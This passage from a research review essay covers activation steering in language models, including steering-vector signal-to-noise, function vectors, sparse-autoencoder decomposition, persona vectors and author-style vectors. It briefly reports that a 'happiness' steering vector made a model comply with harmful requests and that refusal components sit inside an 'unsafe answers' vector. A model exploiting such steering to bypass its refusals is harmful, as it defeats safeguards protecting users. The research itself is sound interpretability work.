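The SNR's correlation with steerability was 0.76, and 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Steerability here is the rate at which the preference for one answer over the other grew with λ. A longer v can increase both this rate and the SNR, so part of the correlation may come from length alone. But the average agreement in direction between v and the individual differences, which ignores length, predicted steerability almost as well.

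Their second experiment weakens Braun's conclusion. They built artificial codes by adding a multiple of a known concept direction to a random mixture of other directions, then computed a steering vector in the usual way. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction. The concept was perfectly linear in these codes, so a low SNR meant only that the average contained too much of the other directions. Unreliable steering may therefore come from a poor estimate of a valid direction. The experiment can't show that real concepts are linear, because they constructed the codes with a linear concept.

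### Vectors that steer but can't be decoded

A function vector is a steering vector that makes a model perform a task, such as naming the capital of a given country. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) computes function vectors by subtracting the average code for prompts without worked examples from the average for prompts with them. It covers 12 tasks and six models, for a total of 72 combinations.

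Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, predicting the next token, to a code from an earlier layer. Each method passed if it was right more than 10% of the time, and the lens counted as right if the correct token was among its ten best guesses. Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens passed but steering failed, but there were only three. In ten cases, steering passed although the lens failed at every layer. With capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering was right 88.0% of the time and the lens 5.6%.

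A small nonlinear network could read the answer from the codes in five of the ten cases. In the other five, every decoder failed.

The lens and the other decoders were applied to codes to which no vector had been added, which makes this result less paradoxical than it sounds. Decoding tested whether the model was already working out the answer, while steering tested whether a vector could make it do so. A vector could act as an instruction to name the capital without containing "Paris", and Nadaf interprets the vectors in much the same way, as instructions for a computation. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, since steering counted as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token.

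Frising and Balcells (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then fitted linear regressions to predict the scores from the model's codes. The resulting directions also separated adjectives such as those for outgoing and shy people. When used as steering vectors, the directions changed which statements the model chose from a list but had little effect on its open-ended answers. Part of the reason may be that they were regression weights, and so a probe rather than a displacement.

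### Splitting a steering vector with a sparse autoencoder

If a steering vector mixes several concepts, it might be possible to separate them afterwards. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) try this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* with a sparse autoencoder, an autoencoder whose code has only a few nonzero entries for any input. Its decoder uses these entries as weights to reconstruct the input as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed list shared by all inputs.

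They start with answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, such as unsafe and safe ones. Like LinearVC, they pair each token's code with the most similar code from the other set. Subtracting one code from the other should remove most of what the token contributes. They then train the autoencoder on these differences, steer the model with each resulting vector, and ask another language model to describe the effect.

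The steering vector for unsafe answers contained components related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour as expected. An ordinary steering vector can therefore combine parts that have different effects.

This doesn't show that the autoencoder found the model's own concepts. Language models acting as judges discarded vectors with overlapping effects, so the remaining vectors were bound to look distinct. Yao and colleagues also point out that requiring sparsity reduces the number of possible decompositions but generally leaves more than one. Hiramatsu and colleagues say that they use "disentanglement" to mean finding consistent, interpretable features, which is looser than the strict sense of the term.

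### Persona vectors

A language model's persona is the counterpart to a speaker's identity, because a model can answer the same question in many characters. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) explains that such a vector is derived by contrasting answers that express a trait with neutral ones.

The largest of these studies is *The Assistant Axis*, in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. In each role, the models answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts, and a model's average activations over its answers became its vector for that role. Because the questions are the same, much of the content cancels out when roles are compared, as it does when two speakers read the same sentences. Some content remains, because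 a pirate's advice differs from a lawyer's in substance as well as tone.

Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variance among the role vectors. The main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and consultants, with the model's ordinary assistant persona near the reviewer and consultant end. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities. Strong steering also often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

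The persona directions accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in codes from ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest is probably content and syntax. These percentages don't show whether persona and content occupy separate subspaces, because content could also vary along the persona directions. The test used on speech models could help here: an experimenter would project out the persona directions and check whether a probe can still read the topic but not the role.

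Traits also overlap with one another. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that directions for different personality traits are correlated, for example those for agreeableness and openness. Forcing them to be perpendicular made steering substantially weaker, so the shared part apparently contributes to the steering effect. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), another study found that traits can be combined by adding their vectors when those vectors are already roughly perpendicular.

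### Author style and topic

Writers are an even closer parallel to speakers, because two writers can describe the same thing in different words. But writers also tend to write about their own subjects, so style is correlated with topic, much as a speaker's accent is correlated with the words they use.

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. They take three research abstracts by one author and have a language model write an abstract of each paper from an outline. For each paper, they subtract the average code of the model's version from that of the author's version, then average the differences over the three papers. This gives a steering vector for the author's style with the topic held fixed. They add the vector at three middle layers while the model writes an abstract for a fourth paper,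 then use a classifier to attribute the result to one of 203 authors.

| Abstract of one of the author's papers | Attributed to the author |
|---|---|
| Written by the author | 53.2% |
| Written by the model without steering | 31.0% |
| Steered with the difference vector | 34.5% |
| Steered with vectors predicted by a network | 35.0% |
| Written with weight changes predicted by a network | 36.5% |
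| Written by a fine-tuned model that reads the three abstracts | 49.8% |

Guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time, so the unsteered model's 31.0% comes almost entirely from the topic. Steering with the difference vector adds only 3.5 points, or seven abstracts. Popp and colleagues warn that even this gain might reflect a general shift towards human writing, since they didn't check whether one author's vector works for another. Fine-tuning raised the success rate much more but made the abstracts repetitive. A language model that compared the generated abstracts with the real ones preferred the fine-tuned model's in 38.1% of cases and the unsteered model's in 97.9%.

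When the fine-tuned model wrote up someone else's paper in the target author's style, the classifier attributed the text to the target author only 0.3% of the time. Either the style didn't carry over to a new topic or the classifier couldn't recognize it there.

The difference vectors and the predicted vectors worked about equally well but were nearly perpendicular, with average cosine similarities between −0.05 and −0.03. Popp and colleagues conclude that steering towards a style doesn't require one particular direction. They are right, but the style of the model's output could still depend on a single direction in its activations. Suppose it depends only on the first number of a two-number code. Adding either (1, 1) or (1, −1) raises that number by 1, even though the two vectors are perpendicular.

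Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) argue in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* that style needs several directions. They have a model rewrite an author's text to reverse one aspect of its style at a time, such as tone or figurative language, and derive a steering vector for each aspect. These vectors share a large component, but the parts left after removing it average 63% of the vectors' length and often point in opposing directions. Some opposition is expected, because removing a shared component tends to leave vectors pointing away from one another.

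On a set of Reddit posts, a merger of four aspect vectors scored 0.485 for similarity to the author's style, while an ordinary steering vector without separate aspects scored 0.055. However, the vector for figurative language alone scored 0.463, so most of the improvement apparently came from a better contrast between texts, and little from combining aspects. The four vectors are also merged before they reach the model, so this is another one-vector edit.

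The rewrites show that it is hard to change one aspect of a text at a time. When Tran and colleagues asked for a change of vocabulary, vocabulary changed most in 98.5% of the rewrites. When they asked for a change of structure, structure changed most in only 25.5%.

### How steering compares with swapping faces and voices

Adding a steering vector to a language model corresponds to adding a constant vector in LinearVC, which changed voices much less convincingly than a rotation did. The predicted weight changes in the table above are roughly comparable to the rotation, because their effect depends on what the model is writing. When Popp and colleagues applied both methods to the same three layers, weight changes scored 36.5% for style and predicted steering vectors scored 34.0%, a difference of five abstracts. The steered text had better quality. The gap between the two methods may be smaller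 in language models than in speech models, but this test is too small to tell.

A more important difference is that steering usually has no target output to compare against. A converted voice can be compared with real recordings of Ben, but there is no record of what a language model would have said if it were slightly more honest. Braun, like Bhattarai and Alhanai, therefore measured preferences between two fixed answers, while Gao and colleagues relied on a language model's judgement. Author style is an exception, because the output can be compared with the author's own abstract of the same paper.

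Researchers also have no agreed list of factors for language models. Speech researchers argue about accent and rhythm, but they agree that a converter should keep the words and change the voice. Editing a language model with one vector has to leave all its other properties unchanged, including topic, tone, honesty and caution. Researchers find side effects only if they look for them. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite a "happiness" vector that made a model comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias that made age bias worse.

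### Does linear steering reveal real structure?

The main evidence that it does comes from vectors that keep working outside the conditions that produced them. In Nadaf's study, the vector for naming opposites in the base Llama model had an accuracy of 73.8% with the prompt wording used to compute it and 74.4% with other wordings. The vector evidently captures something about the task that doesn't depend on the prompt's wording.

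The same structure also appears in different models. Lu and colleagues found that the positions of the 275 roles along the main persona direction were correlated across their three models, with all correlations above 0.92. They also found nearly the same directions in a version of Gemma not yet trained as an assistant. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* reports that the pattern of similarities between trait directions in a model closely matches people's impressions of personality, with warmth and competence as the two main axes. We would not expect these results if the directions were arbitrary and just happened to disturb a model's output.

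One objection is that steering tests only how the later layers respond to an added vector. Nadaf cites a study that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produced the same behaviour, so steering successfully with a vector is poor evidence that the model represents the behaviour along that direction. Averaging also hides effects specific to a combination of factors. If honesty takes a different form in medical and legal answers, the difference of averages blends the two forms, just as a speaker's average code hides that speaker's particular way of saying each sound.

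The researcher chooses the contrast, and almost any contrast yields a vector. By the impossibility theorem, unlabelled data alone can't identify the true factors. Researchers can use labels such as "honest" or "extraverted" to identify them, but only by assuming that the model's representations follow the same categories.

The evidence seems strong enough to conclude that steering vectors aren't arbitrary. It suggests that later layers use these directions consistently across different prompts and, to some extent, across models. But it doesn't show that each concept has one direction that can be changed without affecting other concepts. A better test would apply a single vector to texts on many unrelated topics, then compare the results with texts by people who really differ in the one trait the vector is meant to change.
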